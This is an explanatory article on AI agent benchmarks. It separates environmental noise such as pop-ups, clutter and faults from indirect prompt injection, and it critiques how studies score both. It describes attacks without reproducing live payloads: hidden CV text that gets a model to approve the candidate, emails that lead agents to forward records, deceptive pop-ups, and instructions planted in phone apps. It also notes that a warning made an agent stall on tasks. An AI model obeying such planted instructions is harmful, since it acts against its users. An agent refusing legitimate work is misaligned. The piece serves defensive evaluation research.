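# Distracting content in agent benchmarks: separating environmental noise from injection attacks

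## What counts as noise and what counts as an attack

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command-line terminal, over many steps. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent decides which steps to take. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking assistant as its running example. The user asks the assistant to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The assistant searches a recipe database, asks which dish the user prefers, checks the pantry and orders what is missing.

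At each step, the agent receives an observation from the environment, such as the text of a page, a screenshot, a file or the output of a command. Browser agents often get an accessibility tree, the abbreviated version of a page that browsers generate for assistive software. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how web agents turn observations into actions. A program collects the page, condenses it and combines it with the user's goal in a prompt. The model responds with an action, the program executes that click or keystroke, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the goal achieved. The program around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model together. For example, a scaffold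 that strips pop-ups from the page text will make its model look immune to them.

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks, each with an environment to work in and a check that decides whether the agent succeeded. The check usually concerns the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. These environments tend to be tidier than real ones. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) object in *WAREX* that web benchmarks assume sites never fail and nobody tampers with them. Real pages and folders are full of banners, promotions and outdated notes, and some of their content is hostile.

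### An injection attack in one example

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The recruiter's software supplied the CV as data, but the model followed part of it as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the operator's instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Databases had a similar problem, and strictly separating commands from data solved it. Language models have no such internal separation, and David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed.

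This is indirect prompt injection, or an injection attack: someone plants an instruction in content the agent will read, in order to redirect it. The text that carries the instruction is the payload. With an agent the stakes rise, because the agent can send email, move money and delete files. In a public competition that CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They found at least one attack that worked on every model. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

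### Five kinds of unwanted content

Planted instructions are only one of the things that can send a run astray, and on most ordinary pages they are probably the rarest.

Technical faults are the clearest case of noise. Kara and colleagues reproduce them by routing the agent's traffic through a program that adds ten-second delays, returns server errors, or holds back a page's scripts so that buttons look broken or missing. A fault withholds something the agent needs, and the agent should respond as a person would, by refreshing the page and trying again.

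Inert clutter gives the agent extra content without blocking anything it needs or telling it to do anything. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) uses a simulated setting to test assistants that offer help unprompted. Some tests add two, four or six spurious notifications a minute, and separate tests make tools fail with a set probability. This separation is sensible because ignoring a busy notification feed and recovering from a failed call are different skills. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) groups redundant and misleading tool output together as "tool noise", although redundant output only gives the agent more to read, while misleading output can cause reasoning errors.

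Some stray instructions request an action but are harmless and have no attacker behind them. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such instructions. In one task, the agent must recover records from a damaged database. It finds a note that explains the damage, and next to the explanation is an unrelated line about saving the operating system's kernel version to a file. The explanation is a cue, meaning content the agent needs for the user's task, and the kernel line is a distractor, meaning irrelevant content that may draw the agent into some other action.

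Companies also design some content to persuade or mislead people, including advertisements, sponsored results and dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (2025) defines dark patterns as deceptive interface designs that steer users to the designer's preferred outcome, whatever the users intended. For example, a shop may add a warranty to the cart without asking, or pair a large "free trial" button with a tiny cross to close the box. Although these designs target people, agents fall for them too. When a site contained a single dark pattern, the six web agents that Ersoy and colleagues tested fell for it 41% of the time on average.

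Instructions planted for agents vary in purpose. Google searched an archive of the public web for them and found pranks that change an assistant's tone, publishers' guidance on how to summarise a page, promotion of particular businesses, and attempts to keep AI readers away. It also found a small number that aimed to steal data or delete files. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

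Two properties sort most of this: whether the content calls for an action, and whether someone placed it to redirect the agent.

| Kind of content | Example | Calls for an action? | Placed to redirect the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fault | A page that loads without its buttons | No | No |
| Inert clutter | Unrelated notifications | No | No |
| Harmless stray instruction | A leftover note about saving a log | Yes | No |
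| Material meant to persuade or mislead people | A "free trial" pop-up | Usually | Placed to redirect people |
| Instruction planted for agents | Hidden text in a CV | Yes | Yes |

Environmental noise is everything with a plain "no" in the last column. Manipulative design does not fit neatly under either label. Somebody placed it to change behaviour, and an agent that shops for a person is exposed to it as the person would be. It also does not always call for an action, since the warranty already in the cart is bought unless the agent removes it.

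### Identical words, different labels

You can usually tell from reading a text whether it calls for an action, but often not whether someone placed it there to redirect the agent. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical document with a line telling the reader to send the completed report to a given address. That line is material to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate order if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The sender can matter as much as the task. For example, an email requesting details of a stock-market flotation is routine from a colleague but suspicious from a stranger.

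*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for injection attacks that several 2026 studies still use, also contains instructions that the agent should follow. In one of its user tasks, shown among the samples on Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo* page, the agent has to read a file of landlord's notices and follow the instructions in it precisely. An agent that refuses every instruction it finds in a file will fail that task.

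Some earlier definitions treated any prompt inside outside data as an injection, which would make a recipe's oven temperature an attack. Siu and colleagues call the presence of such a prompt necessary but not sufficient, and they offer a stricter test. Let H(a) equal 1 if an action a serves the objective the user authorised, and 0 if it does not. An indirect injection has occurred when two things hold together:

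- the agent followed an instruction from a source outside the set of authenticated sources;
- H(a) = 0 for the resulting action.

A recipe blog is an unauthenticated source, but baking at the temperature it gives serves the goal of cooking dinner, so H(a) = 1 and the recipe is not an attack. If an agent is summarising customer email and a message gets it to forward the customer records, H(a) = 0 because forwarding them does not serve the task, and the message counts as an attack.

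This is a good definition of a security failure, but it is less useful for explaining a benchmark score because neither condition mentions an attacker. In the kernel example, if the system classes workspace files as unauthenticated, an agent that saves the kernel version meets both conditions, and a colleague's forgotten note counts as an injection. A security team might accept that result, since the agent did take orders from the wrong place, but someone trying to work out whether failures come from clutter or from attackers can't accept it. The test is also an ideal, since Siu and colleagues present H and the tracing of each action to its source as what a checker would need to know, without assuming that anyone can compute them perfectly.

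So the label has to come from outside the text. It depends partly on provenance (who wrote the content, how it got there and why) and partly on the benchmark's threat model, which defines who the attacker is, what they can alter and what they want. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of distracting screens, states clearly that the user and the agent are benign and the environment is not malicious. The paper later adapts such distractions into a deliberate attack. Other benchmarks are less explicit. When Chang and colleagues classified nine injection benchmarks, they marked the trust status of AgentDojo's injected content as unknown because the benchmark does not specify it.

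Outside the laboratory, it may be impossible to find out where a piece of text came from, and its wording is a poor substitute for knowing. Google began its search for injections by looking for typical phrases. Most of the hits were harmless, and many of those were research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google had its Gemini model check the results and then had people review them.

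### Why the label changes the remedy

Agents need better perception and recovery to handle noise. They should notice when a page has not finished loading, retry failed calls, and close banners before carrying on. Defending against attacks requires limits on what untrusted text can cause an agent to do. David C warns against relying on filters for known phrases, since an attacker can keep rephrasing, and recommends fixed safeguards outside the model. He cites a rule that a model handling text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. An agent would then have no access to sensitive tools while reading strangers' email, so the protection would hold even if the model followed the injected instructions.

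Using an injection defence to fix a noise problem can make an agent complete far fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that a standard fixed attack on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, tested on AgentDojo's tasks, worked less than 10% of the time with no defence. Adding PIGuard, which screens for injections, brought that to zero but also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. A team whose agent was failing mostly because of clutter would have lost 35 percentage points of task completion to protect against injections.

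An agent can read a planted instruction perfectly and still obey it, so treating attacks as a perception problem is also a mistake. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models also failed at the attacker's task. That pattern is not a general rule, since CAISI found no uniform relation between capability and robustness. But better perception does not by itself protect an agent. When Ersoy and colleagues turned on vision, most of the agents they tested became more susceptible to dark patterns.

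Retrying does not help with harmless stray instructions, and blanket removal also deletes useful text. In one test by Mavali and colleagues, a filter that rewrites tool output cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini carried out distractors from 65% to 3%, but task completion fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed the cues needed for the task. In these cases, the agent lacks judgement about which instructions are relevant to the user's goal.

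### The standard measurements

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Within each setting, every user task meets every attacker goal, which gives 629 pairs. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures:

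- clean success rate (their "benign utility"): the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present;
- success under attack ("utility under attack"): the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task "without any adversarial side effects";
- attack success rate ("targeted attack success rate"): the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Success under attack and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an agent can get confused and achieve neither goal.

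Small differences in wording change what these figures mean. UK Government BEIS's *AgentDojo*, a later implementation, omits the condition about side effects from its description of success under attack. Read literally, that description would count an agent as successful even if it paid both the user's bill and the attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) keeps the AgentDojo measurements and adds the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. That share can only rise as N grows, so it isn't comparable to a single-attempt rate.

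Clean success is also a share of 97 tasks, while the two attack figures are shares of 629 pairs. Banking supplies 16 of the tasks (16%) but 144 of the pairs (23%), because each banking task is paired with nine attacker goals. An agent that failed every banking task, completed all the others and never reacted to an attack would score 83.5% clean and 77.1% under attack. Subtracting one from the other would show a loss of six points that no attack had caused. Comparing each attacked run with a matched control, the same task without the injection, avoids this problem.

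None of the three figures measures harmless distraction. If an agent finishes the user's task and also obeys a forgotten note, the run can pass as a clean success, unless the extra action spoils the task, in which case it is recorded as an ordinary failure. Ma and colleagues partly addressed this in 2024 by scoring each action as correct, distracted or invalid, which separated agents that got diverted from agents that could not do the job. But they scored only the next action on each of 1,198 screens and never ran a task to its end. Mavali and colleagues follow whole runs. They first confirm exposure, meaning that the distractor appeared in what the agent received, and then look for the file or other trace that the agent would have left by carrying it out.

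## Measuring what irrelevant content does without an attacker

To measure the effect of noise alone, an evaluator runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without the noise and compares the success rates. A results table should give the drop both in percentage points and as a share of the clean score (the score without noise), because the two can look very different. In *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pop-ups cut GPT-4o's success on desktop tasks from 5.4% to 1.4%, a loss of 4 points, or 73% of its clean score. In *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pop-ups cut GPT-5.2's score on web tasks from 55.5% to 39.8%, a loss of 16 points, or 28% of its clean score.

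Low clean scores also cause a worse problem: an agent that can hardly operate the screen will seldom follow a distraction on it.

### Weak perception can hide distraction

In 2024, Ma and colleagues tested ten models on simulated screens from four settings: 662 shop pages with a pop-up box, 250 pages of search results, 176 pages of recommended products and 110 chat windows. Each screen contained both cues for the task and distractors. On the search pages, for example, they mixed a fake result written by GPT-4 into real results from Google. They counted an agent as correct if it chose any real result and as distracted if it chose the fake one. They counted an action as invalid if it matched nothing available on the screen.

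The amount of help the agent got in reading the screen also varied. In the basic version, it received only the screenshot and the goal. Another version added a list of the available actions, with no hint about which were distractions. These are the results for three of the models on pop-ups. The last column gives distracted actions as a share of correct and distracted actions combined.

| Model | What it received | Correct | Distracted | Invalid | Distracted share of valid actions |
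|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot and list | 73.0% | 26.0% | 0.9% | 26% |
| SeeClick | Screenshot | 6.6% | 2.2% | 91.2% | 25% |
| SeeClick | Screenshot and list | 78.3% | 12.4% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | Screenshot | 0.3% | 15.9% | 83.8% | 98% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | Screenshot and list | 19.5% | 75.9% | 4.6% | 80% |

SeeClick, a model trained to operate screens, followed the pop-up less often than any other model when it had only the screenshot. But 91% of its actions were invalid, so it rarely followed anything. With the list, its distracted actions rose from 2% to 12% of all actions, even though they made up a smaller share of its valid ones. The same happened on a larger scale with Qwen-VL-chat, whose distracted actions rose almost fivefold while their share of its valid actions fell.

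GPT-4o is a different case because its invalid actions fell by about 6 points while its distracted actions rose by more than 19. Poor perception that had previously masked distraction could therefore account for at most 6 points of the rise, and the rest came from actions that had been correct. The list seems to have made the pop-up more distracting. Ma and colleagues point out that the list both turns the problem into a multiple-choice question and moves information from the image into text. On the pages of recommended products, however, the list cut GPT-4o's distracted actions from 8.0% to 5.7%.

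The share of valid actions is also an imperfect measure, because SeeClick's 25% is based on fewer than 60 screens, presumably the ones easiest for it to read. Publishing all three rates is safest.

### Noise during whole tasks

An agent can recover from a distracted click, for example by closing a coupon it opened by mistake. The 2026 benchmarks of web and desktop agents let the run continue after such a click and score what the agent achieves.

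Bai and colleagues built ten websites with a total of 149 tasks. Scripts check each task at several milestones, and the score is the share of milestones the agent passes, so half-finished tasks earn some credit. Every task has a clean version and six altered ones, two of which add unwanted content. One interrupts the agent with pop-up windows, and the other clutters the page's code with hidden elements, decoys and broken-up text. The eight models tested averaged 54% on the clean sites, 50% with cluttered code and 43% with pop-ups.

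The worst results came from two versions in which some buttons needed a double click instead of a single one, a change unrelated to clutter. The average fell to 31% when the page explained the change and to 26% when it did not. These two versions account for more than 60% of the total loss across all six, so averaging the six into one "robustness" score would mostly measure how agents handle the double-click requirement.

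Despite its name, AgentHijack tests everyday disturbances rather than attacks. Sun and colleagues applied nine of them to each of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that runs in a virtual machine. The strongest existing agent they tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 24% of the clean tasks. It completed 23% with stray marks or subtitles on the screen, 19% with overlapping windows, and 10% with pop-ups. Some agents clicked on pop-ups even when the button they needed was in full view.

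Most of the other models in that test scored so low on clean tasks that their drops with pop-ups are hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's clean score of 4.2% is equivalent to about 16 tasks, and its score with pop-ups to about five.

Step limits may explain part of the damage from pop-ups, since closing one uses a step. Bai and colleagues stopped each run after 100 steps. Their agents averaged between 49 and 80 steps on clean sites, where people needed seven, and pop-ups raised GPT-5.2's average from 66 to 78. Sun and colleagues allowed only 10 or 15 steps (the paper gives both numbers). Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more steps, and repeating the pop-up version with a higher limit would show how many.

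Kara and colleagues studied faults instead of extra content. A program between the agent and the website produced the faults, so they also ran it with no faults switched on as a control. The control made each task about 10% slower but did not reduce success. They compared it with network errors and server errors, and repeated both with three sentences in the prompt telling the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error. All agents in this comparison used GPT-4o.

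| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |

On WebVoyager, this short piece of advice recovered nearly all the performance lost to network errors. The agents had been able to do the tasks but hadn't tried refreshing. On WebArena, the agents tended to give up early, averaging three steps per task with network errors and nearly 13 without them, and the advice helped only partly. On REAL, the advice tripled the number of steps under network errors but did not improve success. It is unclear whether the agents there recovered badly or could not have recovered.

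### Noise in documents, chats and tool output

Agents also take in a great deal of text that never appears on a screen, such as search results, database records and old conversations.

*AgentNoiseBench* adds noise to existing tests of tool use and search. Its "user noise" changes the user's requests by adding ambiguity, contradictions, irrelevant background, changes of subject and questions that probe the agent's limits. Its "tool noise" includes failed calls, incomplete or wrong results, and redundant or misleading output. Across 24 models, with four runs per task, the average score was 20.8% lower with noise, relative to the clean score. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, GPT-5.2's score fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise.

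The 20.8% average reflects harsher noise than agents would ordinarily face. A language model writes the noise, and the benchmark's designers adjusted that model's instructions to hurt OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. They then used the same instructions for every agent, which makes the comparison between agents reasonably fair.

Much of the damage also comes from things other than irrelevant content. AgentNoiseBench reports that failed tool calls did the most harm of any tool noise, while redundant output did relatively little. This fits the web tasks, where interruptions did more harm than clutter. However, the detailed figures behind this breakdown look unreliable. In the airline tasks, all 16 models listed have exactly the same score with boundary-probing users as with no noise. For 15 of the 16, the score with redundant tool output is identical to the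 score with redundant user messages. Separate runs would almost never produce that many matches, so somebody should rerun the breakdown before anyone builds on it.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested how distracting context affects reasoning. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes 11 existing datasets and presents each problem in four ways: alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that a model writes to resemble the question without helping to answer it. They checked whether the added text accidentally helped, and removed 2.7% of the data.

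Distractors did much more harm when they were closely related to the question. On MultihopRAG, where the model has to combine facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% with no distractor, 81% with a random document and 33% with a hard negative. On competition mathematics, a hard negative lowered its score only from 88% to 83%. This difference is unsurprising, since a made-up passage can easily pass for evidence about the world but is less likely to disrupt a calculation. Hard negatives are therefore a borderline case of "irrelevant content", because a passage that looks like evidence is misleading as well as useless.

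Unrelated chat histories were surprisingly harmful in tool-use tasks. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, τ²-bench's predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% with no distractor, 70% with a random document, and only 40% with a random chat history. This may be because chats are full of requests and documents usually aren't. If so, tests with random chats partly measure the effect of harmless stray instructions.

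The headline result, a drop of up to 80%, needs some unpacking. It belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, and it depends on how Lee and colleagues average the 11 datasets. They use the harmonic mean, which is the number of datasets n divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores x:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so one very bad dataset can sharply lower a harmonic mean. With hard negatives, this model scored 0.8% on τ-bench's retail tasks, and the reciprocal of that score accounts for over 70% of the sum in the denominator. The harmonic mean falls from 32.4 to 6.3, a drop of 81%. The ordinary mean of the same scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a smaller but still serious drop of 45%.

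Another of the paper's claims doesn't match its own results. Lee and colleagues write that random distractors were enough to make models misaligned, and cite lower scores on BBQ, a test of social bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 33.7%. But their table shows that the lower scores came from hard negatives. With random documents or chats, both models stayed between 84% and 90%.

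Their comparison of models with and without tools is more directly relevant to agents. Retrievers and calculators improved scores on clean problems but lowered them in all three noisy conditions. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely too heavily on what tools return, and that a mistaken idea from one step carries over into later ones. If so, single-question tests will underestimate how much noise hurts an agent.

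### Screenshots and accessibility trees

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) put pop-ups into the accessibility tree as text instead of into the screenshot. They stopped runs at a chosen step, inserted an advertisement, survey or notification, and asked each model for its next action. Another model judged whether that action was faithful to the situation. Most models went wrong on 0 to 2% of the pop-ups, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 8.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 15.0%.

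GPT-4o followed none of the pop-ups in Zhang and colleagues' study, but it followed 6.5% of those in Ma and colleagues' screenshots. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the form of the observation may explain such differences, and that better-designed observations could reduce distraction. This is plausible, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Ma and colleagues gave the agent the loose goal of browsing a website, and it had to deal with the pop-up before doing anything else. Zhang and colleagues' agents were partway through specific tasks, with a history to keep them on task. The scoring also differed, and across the whole benchmark the judging model agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a sample of 160 cases. GPT-4o also became more distracted when Ma and colleagues gave it the options as text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that text protects agents.

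Better evidence comes from changing the input channel within one study. When Ersoy and colleagues turned on vision, most of their agents became more susceptible to dark patterns. But dark patterns are designed to manipulate, so the result may not apply to ordinary clutter. To test clutter, an evaluator would need to show the same pop-up to the same model at the same step, once as an image and once as text.

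The same distraction may not be equivalent in a screenshot and an accessibility tree. In a screenshot, a box covers whatever lies beneath it. In an accessibility tree, it may add only a few lines, with the button underneath still listed and apparently available. An obstruction can also be invisible in the screenshot. *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes a transparent frame laid over the page, which imitates invisible advertising overlays that intercept clicks. An agent working from screenshots would see a normal page and find that its clicks did nothing.

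Even a low chance of following each pop-up can add up over a long run. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of following each pop-up, it will follow at least one in about 18% of runs with ten pop-ups (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18).

### Choices in adding noise

Anyone adding noise to a benchmark has to decide what kind to add, how much, when, and whether the agent can ignore it. The last choice probably matters most. An agent can ignore the subtitles that barely affected UI-TARS, but it has to respond to a pop-up. It also matters how hard the pop-up is to dismiss. Kara and colleagues report that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups with a close button correctly. Bai and colleagues used pop-ups with varying prompts and ways of responding, and every model they tested performed worse. A claim that an agent is robust to pop-ups is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the pop-ups.

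Most of these results come from a single level of noise. Bai and colleagues can vary the intensity of their noise but tested only a moderate setting. In the version with unreliable clicks, for example, actions failed 35% of the time at that setting. Sun and colleagues tested several levels of some disturbances, such as the number of marks on the screen and of accidental mouse clicks, and success declined gradually as the level rose. Testing several levels is more useful than testing one, because a deployed agent may meet much less noise than a benchmark contains, or much more.

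AgentNoiseBench compared noise introduced early, midway and late in a run, and most models did worst when it came midway. The paper attributes this to agents being cautious at the start and having few choices left at the end, while in between they act confidently on whatever they have gathered. But late noise may have a weak effect simply because some runs have already failed, and others have ended, before it appears. Comparing only runs that were still on course when the noise appeared would help distinguish these explanations.

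The noise should also be the same for every agent. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) has each agent's own model write the pop-ups to suit the app on the screen. This makes them realistic, but two agents may face different interruptions, and an agent could do well because its model writes less distracting ones. The benchmark keeps 92 ready-made pop-ups as a fallback, and showing those to every agent would solve this problem.

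Finally, the task must remain solvable, or we learn nothing about the agent when it fails. To check this, Bai and colleagues had computer science graduate students attempt the tasks. The students passed every checkpoint in all seven versions, though pop-ups raised their average from 7.0 steps to 9.7. Human success does not fully establish that the agent could complete the tasks, since it works through a scaffold that may lack something as basic as a refresh command. Kara and colleagues' result on WebVoyager is stronger evidence of this because the agent itself recovered.

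Another way is to restrict what the noise can do. *ENVS* (2026) includes a noisy version of OSWorld in which a simulated second user does short, harmless things in other applications while the agent works. The noise follows three rules:

- it sends keystrokes and clicks only to windows that it has opened itself;
- it never touches files that the scoring depends on;
- the agent can recover from any disturbance within a few ordinary actions.

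Two of the disturbances Sun and colleagues use, disconnecting the network and demanding a login, would probably break the last rule. They describe agents that keep trying without a connection or face a password they do not know. Their improved agent has a second model that checks the environment at the start and requests a restart if something is wrong. It would be sensible for an agent to stop and report the fault, but a benchmark that scores only task completion would count this as a failure. Such cases need their own category in the results.

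### Which results are out of date

Newer models have replaced all the leading commercial models in these studies. The table shows how old each set of results is and two other differences that make the scores hard to compare.

| Study | What the agent receives | What the score counts | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Screenshots, some with a list of actions | One action | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
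| Kara and colleagues | Page text, usually with screenshots | Completed tasks | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS |
| Zhang and colleagues (pop-ups) | Accessibility tree | One action | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Sun and colleagues | Screenshots | Completed tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, UI-TARS-1.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | Text | Mostly correct answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b |
| *AgentNoiseBench* | Text | Completed tasks | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
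| Bai and colleagues | Screenshots and page code | Checkpoints passed | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |

The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on desktop tasks are of historical interest only, but newer models do not consistently handle distractions better in these studies. In AgentNoiseBench, tool noise on τ²-bench lowered GPT-4.1's score by 46% of its clean value and the later GPT-5.2's by only 25%. On the search tasks, however, GPT-4.1 lost 7% and GPT-5.2 lost 24%. In Bai and colleagues' tests, pop-ups lowered GPT-5.2's score by 16 points and the older o4-mini's by 11.

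## Why a failed run does not show its cause

Pop-ups lower agents' scores even in benchmarks with no attacker. When an agent fails in a benchmark that does have an attacker, it may have obeyed the attacker, wasted its steps on a distraction, or been unable to do the task in the first place. Benchmarks also differ in which of these they count as a successful attack.

### Pop-ups that did nothing

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) tested five models on screens with fake pop-ups. By default, the pop-up contained a short summary of the user's request, an instruction on where to click and an "OK" button, and it appeared at every step where the screen had room for it. The test used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images.

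The test program discarded any click on a pop-up, so the click only used up one of the agent's 15 steps on OSWorld or 30 on VisualWebArena. Average task success still fell from about 35% to 18%, a reported relative drop of 47%. This drop is a distraction effect, because agents ran out of steps or strayed from the task, and no click took them to an attacker's site. Zhang, Yu and Yang point out that the result understates the danger, since a real click could download malware.

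The other headline figure, an attack success rate of 86%, is the share of steps with a pop-up on the screen at which agents clicked it, so an agent that clicked ten times in one run contributed ten successes. Rates per step and per task can differ widely. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo clicked at 10% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks.

The effect of the wasted clicks on success depended heavily on the tasks and the step limit. On VisualWebArena, agents clicked pop-ups at 73% of steps, yet average success fell only from 53% to 46%. Agents could complete more than half of those tasks within five steps, so they had plenty of steps to spare. OSWorld tasks take longer and had the tighter limit. There, agents that received screenshots with numbered labels on the clickable items clicked pop-ups at 92% of steps, and their success fell from 36% to 6%.

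Further tests changed one feature of the pop-up at a time. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, both with labelled screenshots.

| Pop-up | OSWorld: steps with a click | OSWorld: tasks completed | VisualWebArena: steps with a click | VisualWebArena: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52% | – | 64% |
| Repeats the user's request | 92% | 8% | 62% | 46% |
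| The same, marked "ADVERTISEMENT" | 78% | 14% | over 55% | 53% |
| Fake virus alert | 58% | 26% | 1% | 54% |
| Tells the agent to click a random target | 14% | 10% | 4% | 35% |
| Blank | 4% | 38% | 0% | 53% |

The blank pop-ups are the most useful for working out causes. They contained no text, and GPT-4o never clicked one on VisualWebArena. But it completed only 38 of the 72 tasks with blank pop-ups, compared with 46 without pop-ups and 33 with the default ones. That is a loss of eight tasks with blank pop-ups, compared with 13 for the full attack. On OSWorld, the corresponding losses were seven tasks and 22. The samples are small, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers on OSWorld varied at random, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, ordinary clutter accounts for a good deal of the drop seen under the full attack.

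On VisualWebArena, the fake virus alert, which was designed to trick people, did about as much damage as a blank box. GPT-4o hardly ever clicked the alert, but at 62% of steps it clicked the pop-up that repeated the user's request. It may well have mistaken that pop-up for part of the user's task. If so, it clicked because it misread the screen, and the clicks are little evidence of whether it would knowingly follow instructions from someone other than the user. The form of the observation also mattered. When GPT-4 Turbo received plain screenshots on OSWorld, it clicked the virus alert at 90% of steps, apparently to deal with the virus before starting work.

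Labeling the pop-up "ADVERTISEMENT" helped only a little. This is weak evidence about ordinary advertisements because the rest of the pop-up still repeated the user's request and included an instruction to click.

Pop-ups that tell the agent to click a random point or item give a rough estimate of how often it would hit a pop-up by luck. Agents shown these clicked the pop-up itself at 4% to 14% of steps across the three test settings. But they were still following the pop-up's instruction. On VisualWebArena, this led them to click real links and buttons, and they completed fewer tasks than with any other pop-up in the table. The attack success rate of 4% understates this harm because it counts only clicks on the pop-up. Blank pop-ups are a better baseline for accidental clicks because they give no instruction to follow, and agents clicked them at 0% to 4% of steps.

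### Tasks the agent would have failed anyway

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, hid malicious instructions in the emails, messages, web pages, files and tool results that an agent reads while using 13 Android apps. They sorted the 142 runs of each agent into five outcomes. For the model Qwen3.5-397B, the counts were:

- executed (the agent carried out the attack): 59;
- partial (it took at least one step towards the attacker's goal but did not reach it): 5;
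- defended (it resisted the attack and completed the user's task): 58;
- stalled (it resisted the attack but failed the user's task): 2;
- run failed (it never reached the injection): 18.

The same model completed 89 of the 142 tasks without attacks and 58 with them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacks severely disrupted the agent's ability to do its job, but the drop of 31 tasks is hard to interpret for several reasons.

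The figure of 58 includes only defended runs. If an agent carried out the attack and also completed the user's task, the benchmark recorded the run as executed. This is a sensible rule for measuring security, but it means the agent could have completed anywhere from 58 to 117 of the user's tasks under attack. If it completed the user's task in 31 of the 59 executed runs, completion did not fall.

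The 18 runs that never reached the injection also count as failures, although the injection cannot have made them fail. Any of these tasks that the agent completed in the clean test would add to the apparent damage. Each setting also had only one run, so some results could have changed by chance.

Chen and colleagues write that a majority of the 64 derailed runs, those scored as executed or partial, would have failed even without an attack, but they do not give a count. The agent completed 89 tasks in the clean test, and only 78 tasks fall outside the derailed group, so it must have completed at least 11 of the derailed tasks when there was no attack. If the claim about a majority is right, it completed at most 31 of them. That leaves between 33 and 53 derailed tasks that the agent had also failed in the clean test.

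None of this makes the attacks less serious. If an agent forwards a phishing link, it hardly matters to the recipient whether the agent could have finished its original task. The attack success rate of 52% (64 of the 124 runs that reached the injection) remains a valid security result, but the counts do not show how many tasks failed because of the attacks.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a struggling agent follows the injected instruction as a shortcut because it is clearer than the task. This is plausible, but harder tasks may also differ in other ways, such as how long the agent spends reading content that contains the attack. Putting the same injection into an easier version of the task would help separate these explanations.

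The same uncertainty affects their test of a defence. A warning in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) reduced executed attacks from 59 to 42, but defended runs rose only from 58 to 60, while stalled runs rose from 2 to 20. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the warning mostly made the agent refuse or give up. But an agent that could not do most of the tasks on which attacks had succeeded would stall on them even if it learned to ignore the attacks perfectly, so the published counts fit both explanations.

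### Weak agents can look safe

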